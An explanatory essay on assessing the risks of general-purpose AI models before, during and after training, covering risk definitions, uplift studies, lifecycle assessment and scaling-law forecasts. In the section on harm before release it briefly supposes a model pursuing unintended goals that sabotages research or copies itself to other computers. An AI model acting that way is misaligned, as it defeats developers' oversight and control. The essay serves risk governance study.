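# Assessing the risks of AI models before, during and after training, and weighing severity against likelihood

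## Risk, harm and the stages of building an AI model

Assessing the risk of an AI model means identifying the harms it could cause, estimating how severe and how likely they are, and judging whether the result is acceptable. Most of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and medical devices. Developers of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many kinds of task, adopted it recently. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated written plans in 2025 for managing risk as their models grow more capable. The borrowed methods fit imperfectly because, while a braking system has one job in a known setting, people use general-purpose models in ways their developers never listed.

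### The life of a model

A developer first plans the model, deciding how large it will be, what data it will train on and how much computing power to buy. There is nothing to test at this stage. Staff then collect and clean the training data. They can remove material they do not want the model to learn, such as dangerous technical knowledge.

Pre-training comes next and uses the most computing power. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model, and an algorithm corrects the model's mistakes by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal parts connect. Bengio and colleagues estimate that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge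 but is not yet adapted to a particular use.

Developers shape the base model's behaviour in post-training. They fine-tune it on chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and a reward signal makes the desirable ones more likely. The reward may be based on human raters' preferences or, for mathematics and code, on an automatic check that the answer is right. Post-training also makes models more capable, and recent gains in ability have come increasingly from this stage and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

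Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them. Some tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that produce a score. In red-teaming, people or programs look for ways to make the model misbehave. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model. Developers also build a system around the model, adding a chat window, filters that block harmful requests, or software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks as an agent.

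Many models then go into internal use, where the developer's staff work with them, often before the public can. Outsiders see very little of this period. The developer then releases the model in one of two main ways. It may keep the weights on its own computers and sell access, or it may publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Updates after release include further fine-tuning, new tools, new sources of information and repairs.

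Withdrawal comes after the last of the development stages that Bengio and colleagues list. A developer can switch off a model it hosts, but it cannot recall an open-weight model because copies stay on other people's machines.

### Hazard, harm and two meanings of risk

Two international standards supply most of the definitions, but they define risk differently. One is *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) wrote for people who draft safety standards. It defines a **hazard** as a potential source of harm. **Harm** is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. **Risk** is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

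A model's ability to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is a hazard, and the lost files and money are the harm. ISO/IEC break the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. Here exposure depends on how many would-be criminals can access the model. The event is an attack that uses the model's help, and a victim with good backups may escape most of the damage. An assessor who examines only the model therefore sees only part of what determines the risk.

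The other standard, ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), applies to organisations of every kind. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. A developer unsure of meeting a launch date therefore faces a risk under ISO 31000 but not under Guide 51. Harm to strangers counts under ISO 31000 only to the extent that the organisation includes their safety among its objectives. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes its sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but gives priority to Guide 51 on content, because Guide 51 puts the protection of people first. That division seems right for AI, where most of the people at risk have no say in the developer's objectives. The wording of ISO 31000 may change, as a revision was at the committee-draft stage in March 2026.

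**Severity** is how large a harm would be if it happened. Consumer-product regulators measure it with scales suited to single injuries. The *Risk Lexicon* from the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) describes a European scheme with four classes, ranging from injuries that need only first aid up to death and based partly on whether the injured person can recover. Such a scale cannot distinguish one death from a million. For AI, severity has to cover the number of deaths or people affected, the money lost, and whether anyone could reverse the damage. Some harms also fall outside Guide 51's definition. Discrimination need not injure anyone's health or property, and Ziosi and colleagues report that it is hard to estimate clearly, even in qualitative terms.

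**Likelihood** is the probability that a harm happens, either within a stated period or per use of the model. Statisticians give the word a narrower technical meaning that risk managers don't use. ISO allows likelihood to be a measured frequency or a personal judgement, expressed in numbers or words. The unit matters. US aviation rules count catastrophic failures per flight-hour, and the British nuclear regulator counts deaths per plant-year. A harm that occurs once in a million conversations sounds rare, but it would occur about a thousand times on a service that handles a billion.

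Guide 51 leaves open how to combine severity with likelihood. The commonest way is to multiply them for each possible outcome and add up the results, which gives the **expected harm**:

Expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

where p is the probability of an outcome and s its severity. Suppose the ransomware model brings a 10% chance each year of losses of $2 million, and a 1% chance of losses of $50 million:

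0.10 × $2 million + 0.01 × $50 million
= $0.2 million + $0.5 million = $0.7 million a year

The rarer outcome adds more to the sum than the common one. A steady loss of $0.7 million a year would get the same score, which is one reason to doubt that the sum is enough for assessing catastrophes.

If the developer adds a filter that halves both probabilities, expected harm falls to $0.35 million. The risk that remains after safeguards are in place is the **residual risk**, and the risk before them is the inherent risk. AI companies often also report **marginal risk**, the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. If criminals already have an equally capable model, the marginal risk of a new one may be close to zero while the total risk stays high.

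A product can count as safe even if some risk remains. ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level that is acceptable in a given context under society's current values. They advise drafters to avoid the word "safe" where it adds nothing, since readers tend to take it as a guarantee.

### The order of the work

Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. During planning, the developer defines the model's purpose, lists the misuses it can foresee, and decides how much risk it will accept. Setting the risk limit early matters because a developer who has already seen the results could choose a limit that fits them.

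*Risk identification* means finding and describing what could go wrong. For ransomware, for example, the assessor names the source of the risk (a model that writes code and convincing messages), the event (criminals use it to gather addresses, produce the malware and send phishing emails to smaller companies), the consequences (financial loss and stolen data) and any existing controls.

*Risk analysis* estimates how severe and how likely a model's potential harms are. The assessor asks how many groups would try to cause a given harm, how much time and expertise the model would save them at each step, how often they would succeed, and how much damage each success would do to the victim. This step-by-step account is called a risk model, and it can be useful even before anyone adds numbers.

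In *risk evaluation*, the assessor compares the estimate with the limit set during planning. If the risk exceeds the limit, the developer moves to *risk mitigation* by filtering requests, closing criminals' accounts, restricting access or changing the model. The assessor then estimates the residual risk and compares it with the limit again. These steps repeat until the risk is acceptable or, in principle, until the developer abandons the release.

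The standards divide the sequence differently. ISO 31000 groups identification, analysis and evaluation as "risk assessment", while Guide 51 includes hazard identification in analysis. ISO 31000 also uses the term "treatment" where AI researchers say "mitigation". Treatment is broader because it includes accepting a risk or passing it to someone else, for example through insurance, which may protect a developer's finances without preventing any injuries.

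### A test score is not yet a risk

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. Newcomers often take its result for a statement of risk, and company documents can encourage the mistake, because many developers use levels of ability as the trigger for stronger safeguards. Consider a test that Bengio and colleagues cite, in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Before anyone can state the risk that such a model helps someone build a biological weapon, they also need to know:

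- whether a person without training can draw those answers out of the model, and notice the wrong ones;
- whether good answers lead to success at the bench, where manual skill counts;
- whether that person can obtain the materials and equipment;
- what the same person could achieve with a search engine or another company's model;
- how well the model's refusals and filters hold, and whether a user could strip them out;
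- how many people with access would want to try, over what period;
- how many would die if one succeeded, given disease surveillance, quarantine and stocks of medicine.

Researchers have run experiments on the first two items, and the results differ. AI helps novices a good deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling the odds of a right answer.

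In a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, and the other also had leading AI models with their safety filters off. Only 4 of 77 people in the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet-only group. The AI group got further through the intermediate steps. On cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet-only group, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

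Too few people finished for the trial to be conclusive. Its margin of error runs from a large reduction in the completion rate to more than a doubling, and the models it tested date from mid-2025. Earlier results are also mixed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, tabulates human studies since 2023. Two from 2024 found no significant uplift, while a later trial found that participants with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did about two and a half times as well.

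Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared how much a late version of Beam and a competitor, Kimi K3, helped novices write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Reflection was careful to treat the result as one input to its estimate of marginal risk, and acknowledged that the exercise left out laboratory skill, access to materials and whether the plans would work. It then concluded that neither model offers novices material help. The trial is weak support for that conclusion because it was small, had an outlier and found no statistically significant effect, and failing to detect an effect is weaker evidence than showing there is none.

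There is even less evidence for the items further down the list. Trials cannot measure how many people would attempt an attack, and governments often classify what they know.

### Which harms, and who assesses them

In *misuse*, a person sets out to do harm and the model helps, for example with biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud or covert propaganda. In an *accident*, the model fails at what someone asked of it, for example by inventing a fact, writing faulty code or giving bad medical advice. In *misaligned behaviour*, the model may be entirely competent, but its behaviour conflicts with what people intended. The extreme case is loss of control, where an AI system operates outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues class both accidents and loss of control as "malfunctions". *Wider social harm* comes from very many people using AI at once,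 and can happen without malicious intent or a fault in the model. It could include lost jobs and a weakening of people's own judgement. Most of what follows is about catastrophic misuse and loss of control, because their severity and likelihood are the hardest to weigh.

Developers do most of the risk assessment, since only they have full access to the model before release. Outside evaluators and government bodies also test some models, and a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of the assessment. After release, companies that build products on a model see how it behaves in use, and public databases collect incident reports, most of them submitted voluntarily.

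The value of an outside assessment depends as much on the assessor's access to the model as on their independence from the developer. Ziosi and colleagues point to research on early audits, many of which were called "external" even though the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. An evaluator who can only send a model questions and read its answers is likely to miss risks that one with access to the model's training data and internal workings could find, but developers hesitate to grant that access because they fear theft or leaks.

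## Why assess risk at every stage

The advice to repeatedly assess a model's risks developed between May 2023 and May 2024. Companies and governments adopted it quickly, though they are firmer about some stages than others.

### How the recommendation took shape

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) was an early, detailed proposal for assessing risk at every stage. Its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes. The paper focused on harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before a large training run, developers would test earlier and smaller models for warning signs and write a "training risk assessment". They would test the new model at regular intervals during the run, then use a "deployment risk assessment" to decide whether to release it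 and with what guardrails. Testing would continue after release, because users find new applications and developers keep updating their models. Bad enough results at any point could justify delaying or pausing a training run.

In the same month Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, reported a survey of expert opinion. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and "AGI labs" are companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that are trying to build it. The team invited 92 experts from the labs, academia and civil society. Of the 51 who replied, 25 worked at AGI labs. They rated fifty statements about what the labs should do, and five of those concern the timing of assessment:

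| AGI labs should... | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| assess risk before training a powerful model | 48 of 51 (94%) | 3 |
| assess risk before deploying it | 50 of 51 (98%) | 0 |
| keep testing for dangerous capabilities after deployment | 36 of 37 (97%) | 1 |
| repeat the pre-deployment assessment after significant updates | 41 of 51 (80%) | 7 |
| treat internal use like outside use, with an assessment beforehand | 28 of 36 (78%) | 3 |

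The survey recorded the views of a fairly small circle. Shevlane and six of his co-authors on the evaluation paper appear on the public list of respondents, and two other co-authors helped write the survey, so the results are not independent support for their proposal. The statements were also very general, which Schuett and colleagues suspected had raised agreement, and respondents did not have to give reasons. The team found no public information about any lab assessing risk before training.

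In October 2023, ahead of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* listed practices that leading developers might adopt. They included assessing a model's risks before development, before deployment, and again when a developer fine-tunes the model or connects it to tools. Developers could choose among the practices, and the government did not require any of them.

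Sixteen companies went further at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to assess their models' risks throughout the "AI lifecycle". This includes an assessment before each deployment and, "as appropriate", others before training starts and while it is under way, according to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A company that signed must therefore assess a model before deploying it, but may decide that an earlier assessment is not appropriate. Only the word "lifecycle" covers assessment after release.

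Another clause partly closes the gap. In the extreme, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below limits set in advance. A company probably could not keep a promise about development if it waited until development was over to assess the risks.

The commitments are voluntary. Four more companies have since joined, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR found that nine of the twelve company policies published by December 2025 stated when models should be tested. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also calls for assessment throughout a model's life.

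The case for assessing a model's risks at every stage, rather than only once, depends on three claims. A model can cause harm at every stage, including before release. Evidence about the model accumulates over time, while the developer's options narrow and become more expensive. A finding from one stage may not hold at the next, because the model, its tools and its users change.

### Harm before release

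Testing a product just before sale works well when most of the danger is to the buyer, as with cars or children's toys. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that this approach suits powerful AI badly, because merely possessing such a model can endanger outsiders. Thieves may steal the weights. Employees may misuse a model that nobody outside the company knows about. A model pursuing goals its developer did not intend might sabotage research or copy itself to other computers, and METR thought this could happen even during training.

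Theft is the easiest of these to believe, since it needs only a valuable file and a weakness in security. Misuse by staff and misbehaviour by the model depend more on the model's capabilities and access. Internal use offers plenty of opportunity for both, because companies use their most advanced models in-house for weeks or months before release, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that those models help to build their successors, so a flaw that staff miss could also affect later products.

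Some critics doubt that anyone can assess a model's risk apart from its use. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of phishing. A phishing email can look exactly like an ordinary work email about a deadline, with the malicious part on the web page it links to, which the model never sees. To refuse all phishing emails, the model would have to refuse ordinary emails too. Safety engineers have also traditionally assessed systems for a particular use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) notes that they assess a self-driving vehicle for particular roads, speed limits and weather. On this view, a developer who tests a model before knowing who will use it is testing the wrong thing.

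The critics are right that the risk of phishing, and of any misuse that looks like ordinary work, depends on context. But a model also has a context before release, and an assessor can study it. During training, it includes how secure the data centre is and who would like to break in. During internal use, it includes a workforce with unusual access and few outside observers.

Some abilities would be dangerous in so many settings that they are also worth testing for in the model itself. Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to give early warning of them, for instance when a model becomes able to carry out a complex cyberattack from start to finish. O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), concludes that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it. If risk depends on context, there is good reason to assess it again whenever the context changes,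 and to distrust a developer who offers model tests alone as proof that a release is safe.

### More evidence, fewer options

Before training, a developer can judge risk only from earlier models, small experiments and expert forecasts, but changing the training data or the model's size costs little. Partway through the run, staff can test the model itself, but stopping then wastes the computing power already used. By the end, the developer has paid for the whole run.

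Training also creates a danger that the developer cannot end just by stopping work. METR points out that closing public access prevents further misuse by customers and halting internal use removes the risks of that use, but someone can still steal the weights as long as they exist. After release, customers build products on the model and object if it is withdrawn. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot get them back.

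Filters, monitoring and account bans become practical only once a model has users, and developers can design them more easily after seeing real abuse. But over time, developers have less choice about whether to build the model at all and whether to let copies of it leave the company, and these choices probably matter most for catastrophic harms.

One objection to early assessment is that the evidence is too poor to act on. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a central difficulty in that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. Small models can also be a poor guide to large ones. Even Shevlane and colleagues, who favour early assessment, accept that some abilities emerge only at larger scale and that others get worse before they get better as models grow.

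The difficulty of forecasting a model's abilities seriously limits what anyone can conclude before training. But a developer has to decide how well to protect the model's weights before training produces them, and it can do so without an accurate forecast by asking whether its security would be adequate if the model turned out as capable as experts think plausible. It can also reserve time for tests during the training run and write down which results would make it stop. The UK government suggests setting conservative thresholds, so that a developer acts before a model reaches the level of capability that worries it. If abilities can appear suddenly, a developer that tests only at the end of training is likely to discover them late. Because forecasts can be wrong, a reassuring one doesn't justify skipping the later tests.

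### Findings go out of date

Many months after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, an early large language model, researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step markedly improved its performance, without any change to its weights. Even a careful assessment at its release would have underestimated it. OpenAI's policy, which METR quotes, accordingly treats a one-time capability test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

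Developers also change the models. Engineers freeze aircraft software after certification, but, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* observes, AI developers keep retraining their systems, updating the data and adding tools. Users change as well. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) reports that benchmark scores often fail to predict how safe a system is in practice, because safety depends on who is using it and why. An answer about drug doses might be safe for a pharmacist but dangerous for someone in a crisis.

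Test results from a late version of a model can mislead developers about earlier versions. Shevlane and colleagues warn that tests at the end of a long development process reveal little about the base model, especially if the developer has fine-tuned the final model for safety. Someone who stole an early copy would have a model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

Findings about a model partly carry over when the model changes. If they did not carry over at all, testing would be pointless, since a developer could change the model the next day. If skilled testers could not get a model to perform a task even after fine-tuning it and giving it good tools, a minor update is unlikely to make the difference. More accurately, a finding lasts until something it depended on changes. Assessors can apply this by recording what each conclusion depends on, for example that the model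 has no internet access or that customers cannot fine-tune it.

### If a developer could assess only once

A hypothetical company plans a model, trains it for four months, and lets its staff use it for two months before selling access to the public. Three months after that, it connects the model to a web browser and lets customers fine-tune it. The company can do only one risk assessment, as thorough as it likes, and must choose when to do it.

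If a company assesses risk only before training, it can still change anything about the model, but all its evidence comes from other models. Nobody will check whether the new model turns out to be unexpectedly good at something like finding flaws in software. If the company instead waits until halfway through pre-training, it can examine the model itself and save half the computing bill by stopping. But without a later assessment, it will miss everything the model gains in post-training.

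At the end of training, before staff begin to use the model, the company knows far more about it and can still withhold it from everyone. However, the weights have already existed for some time, and nobody has assessed whether their security is adequate given what a thief would gain. Waiting until just before release adds two months of experience from internal use, but leaves the model's risks unassessed during those months.

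The richest evidence comes after release, from real customers and attackers. The model's browser access and fine-tuning can also be assessed then. But *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) objects to assessing powerful systems only after deployment, because the public is exposed in the meantime. Waiting to learn from the first case is unacceptable when a harm could kill thousands of people.

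If a company assesses a model only once, the best time is probably the end of training, before internal use becomes widespread. METR treats testing by that point as the minimum. The company can then examine the finished model before most people have access to it. But this is too late to prevent a theft during training and too early to cover tools added later, such as a browser. No single date works for both risks, so a company worried mainly about theft should choose an earlier date, and one that expects to add powerful tools should choose a later one.

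### Delay, paperwork and cover

Repeated assessment takes developers time, while most of the benefit goes to other people. At a workshop that Schuett and colleagues held alongside their survey, participants pointed out that labs might give up profit for safety only if their competitors did the same. The survey's respondents were also less keen on repeating the pre-deployment assessment after significant updates than on doing it once. If every small change triggered a full assessment, staff would soon reuse the last report without reassessing the model.

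A rough calculation suggests when repetition is worthwhile. It is worth the cost if:

chance that the assessment changes the decision × loss avoided by the change > cost of the assessment, including delay

Suppose a full assessment costs $5 million and could prevent a $1 billion loss. For a routine update, the chance of a finding that changes the decision might be 1 in 10,000. The expected saving is then $100,000, so the full assessment is not worth its cost. If a cheap automated test shows a sudden jump in ability, the chance might rise to 1 in 100 and the expected saving to $10 million, which would justify the full assessment. These probabilities are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain, but the example shows why a quick screening test should come first.

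Several companies had policies like this by the end of 2025, as METR documents. Anthropic planned a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training scale that also accounts for better methods, or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques. Microsoft planned quick tests during pre-training, after it and before deployment, then at least every six months, with deeper tests for models that showed leading capabilities. The six-month intervals matter because a trigger based on computing power alone would have missed step-by-step prompting, which needed no extra training.

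Assessing a company's models together can also reduce paperwork. METR announced plans in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) to assess whole companies periodically. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such reviews can cover models that have no release date to prompt an assessment, but they cannot replace checks on individual models because a dangerous change may occur between reviews.

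The suspicion that assessments give cover to decisions already made is harder to answer. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc (2023), a Dutch research programme, said that the Bletchley summit was looking increasingly like "safety washing". More specifically, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers have a reason not to test hard for misuse. A developer that finds a danger it cannot fix would have to either release the model despite knowing about it or hold the model back. Similarly, Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, cannot rule out unknown risks, so people who rely on them may feel safer than they are.

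Doing more assessments does not solve these problems, since a company can ignore all of the reports. It helps if outsiders do some of the testing and the company publishes its reasons for going ahead, and it helps more if the company has said beforehand what result would make it stop. Of the twelve policies METR compared, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

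Developers can change course more easily after an early assessment, because fewer people have a stake in a model that does not yet exist. To keep some of that freedom as work continues, Shevlane and colleagues advise developers not to make firm promises to customers or investors about release dates, and to have other useful projects ready to use the computers if a training run has to stop.

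## Assessing risk before training begins

At the planning stage, the assessor works from a plan that sets out the computing power, the model's size, the data and the training method, because there is no model to test yet. The assessor also knows the model's intended users, how the company's earlier models turned out, and how hard it would be to steal files from the company's computers.

Earlier models provide the most useful evidence about a new one, as long as it will resemble them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* how its members compare a new model with one they have already assessed. If the new model is less capable in every area than one they judged safe without safeguards, they can usually end the assessment there. A developer can make a rough version of this comparison for a model that does not exist yet,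 but it is less reliable if that model differs much from earlier ones. The Forum warns that a model with a new kind of input or output that could help with laboratory biology may need thorough assessment, even if it scores below the leading models on general benchmarks.

### From computing power to harm

A forecast of harm uses computing power to predict training loss, loss to predict benchmark scores, scores to predict real-world ability, and ability to predict harm. The forecast becomes less certain with each step.

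In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its **loss** is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and researchers call the formulas that describe this "scaling laws". The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

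L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain however large the model grew, because text is partly unpredictable. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants to hundreds of smaller training runs and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A training run takes roughly 6 × N × D operations.

Take an invented plan for a model with 500 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of data, which needs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations:

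L = 1.69 + 0.043 + 0.077 = 1.81

With ten times the computing power, split evenly between a larger model and more data, the law gives a loss of about 1.775, only 2% lower than for the original plan. A small difference in loss can therefore correspond to a large difference in computing power. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the law to data they recovered from the original paper's charts. Their constants give a loss of about 1.89 for the original plan, and the gap between the two fits is roughly twice the effect of the tenfold increase. Developers avoid most of this problem by fitting the law to their own small runs, using the data and methods they intend to use for the large one.

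To predict a benchmark score from loss, forecasters plot earlier models' scores against their losses and extend the curve. The curve is often S-shaped, so the same drop in loss may change the score slightly or a lot. Forecasters must then use the score as a proxy for performance on real work, where tasks are longer and mistakes compound. Estimating harm also requires a risk model that covers attackers, their resources and the safeguards in their way, and the training plan contains none of this information.

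Some invented numbers show how an error can grow. Suppose that each fall of 0.05 in loss halves the chance of a fatal mistake at each step of a task, and that the model never recovers from a mistake. A developer forecasts a loss of 0.75 and gets 0.70. (Loss depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, so these figures do not compare with the 1.81 above.)

| | Forecast | Outcome |
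|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Chance of a fatal mistake per step | 4% | 2% |
| Success on a 10-step benchmark task | 66% | 82% |
| Success on a 100-step cyberattack | 1.7% | 13% |
| Successful attacks a year, from 20 attempts | 0.3 | 2.7 |

The forecast of loss was wrong by about 7%, and the forecast of successful attacks by a factor of eight. Real AI agents often notice and fix their mistakes, which reduces the effect. Even so, an assessor should not assume that a developer who can predict loss to within a few per cent can predict danger nearly as well.

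### How good the forecasts have been

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early success in predicting a model's performance. Shortly after training began, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of internal code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems of varying difficulty, and did well except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. Other abilities were harder to predict. On a test of whether models judge a bet by its odds or by its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

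Forecasts of agents' capabilities are newer. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by the start of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about 81% by late November 2025, so the forecast was a little high but useful.

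A forecast based on task length was instead too low. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks and found the task length at which each model succeeded half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and was about an hour for the best model in early 2025. Extending the trend by nine months gives about two and a half hours. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, although the margin of error ran from under two hours to about twenty.

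The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend.

Forecasts based on loss also miss capability gains made after pre-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, apparently on Epoch's index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a forecaster who looked only at loss would have predicted hardly any progress.

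In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured this effect in 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. About half of the progress therefore came from something other than better text prediction. Ivanov acknowledges that leading closed models may differ.

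Based on this record, developers can forecast loss well and average ability fairly well, at least for a year or so. They are much worse at forecasting particular abilities, and most risk models depend on those forecasts. Developers can also misjudge a model after training it, as OpenAI did when it underestimated one of its internal models.

### Sudden gains and safety margins

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that progress looks smoother when the test gives partial credit. In the invented cyberattack above, for example, the success rate rises eightfold while the chance of a mistake only halves. Forecasters can track the smoother measure, but risk may still jump because many attacks are also all or nothing. A criminal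 can't use an exploit that is 95% complete, and the next model may supply the missing 5%.

Forecasters also have to know which abilities to track. When OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in a post that Mowshowitz quotes that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

Developers can allow for such surprises by adding a safety margin to their central forecast and preparing for a model that strong. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 suggests how large the margin should be. At the same loss, o3 scored 22 points higher, which is more than a year's progress for the leading models (16.6 points a year on the Epoch trend that Ivanov cites). If a developer forecasts from loss alone and expects its model to land ten points short of a dangerous level, it should plan as though the model will reach that level.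 It will sometimes adopt safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. That is easier to justify for security, which also protects later models, than for cancelling a run.

### What the developer can still change

*Data filtering* is easiest before training, since a developer that wants to remove knowledge later must retrain the model or try to suppress what it has learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on hazardous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models did no worse on unrelated tasks and resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can modify it to stop refusing harmful requests.

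The filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt, so filtering does less to restrain an agent that can search the web. Filtering also works better for removing narrow knowledge than general skills. A developer can leave out papers on enhancing viruses and keep most of biology, but much of what a model needs for hacking is ordinary programming.

The larger the training run, the further the developer has to extrapolate from its last model. A company that planned to use thirty times the computing power of its last model could first train one with five times as much and check its forecast against the result. The intermediate model takes time and money to train, although the company may be able to sell it.

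*Security* takes a long time to build. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) describes five levels of protection, from one that stops amateurs to one that might withstand the most capable states. Moving up a level can mean new hardware, stricter vetting of staff and isolated networks, which a developer can't arrange in the last weeks of a training run. So the developer has to choose the level based on the upper end of the forecast.

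The developer can also write down its *thresholds and stop rules*. A usable rule specifies the test, the result that triggers it, the action that follows and the person who must act. For example, a rule might read, "If any version of the model completes more than two of the ten attack simulations, the head of security halts the run until the weights are in the isolated network." METR found conditions for halting development in company policies, but these are of little use unless someone has also scheduled the tests that could trigger them. SaferAI, a French non-profit, advises developers to do much of their risk-management work before the final training run.

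### Computing power as a legal trigger

Legislators need a threshold that applies before anyone knows what a model can do, and several have based it on the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will, so the notice can arrive before training starts. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. The hypothetical model above, at 6 × 10²⁵ operations, would exceed the European threshold but not the Californian one.

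The computing power used in training is easy to estimate in advance and hard to hide, and it costs enough that rules based on it spare small companies. But it is a crude measure of risk. Better methods let developers get more ability from the same number of operations, so the models that fall under a fixed threshold gradually become more capable. A small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertisements. The thresholds also leave out the computing power a model uses while answering. They seem best used as a first filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny, as Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds*. The paper advises against using them alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

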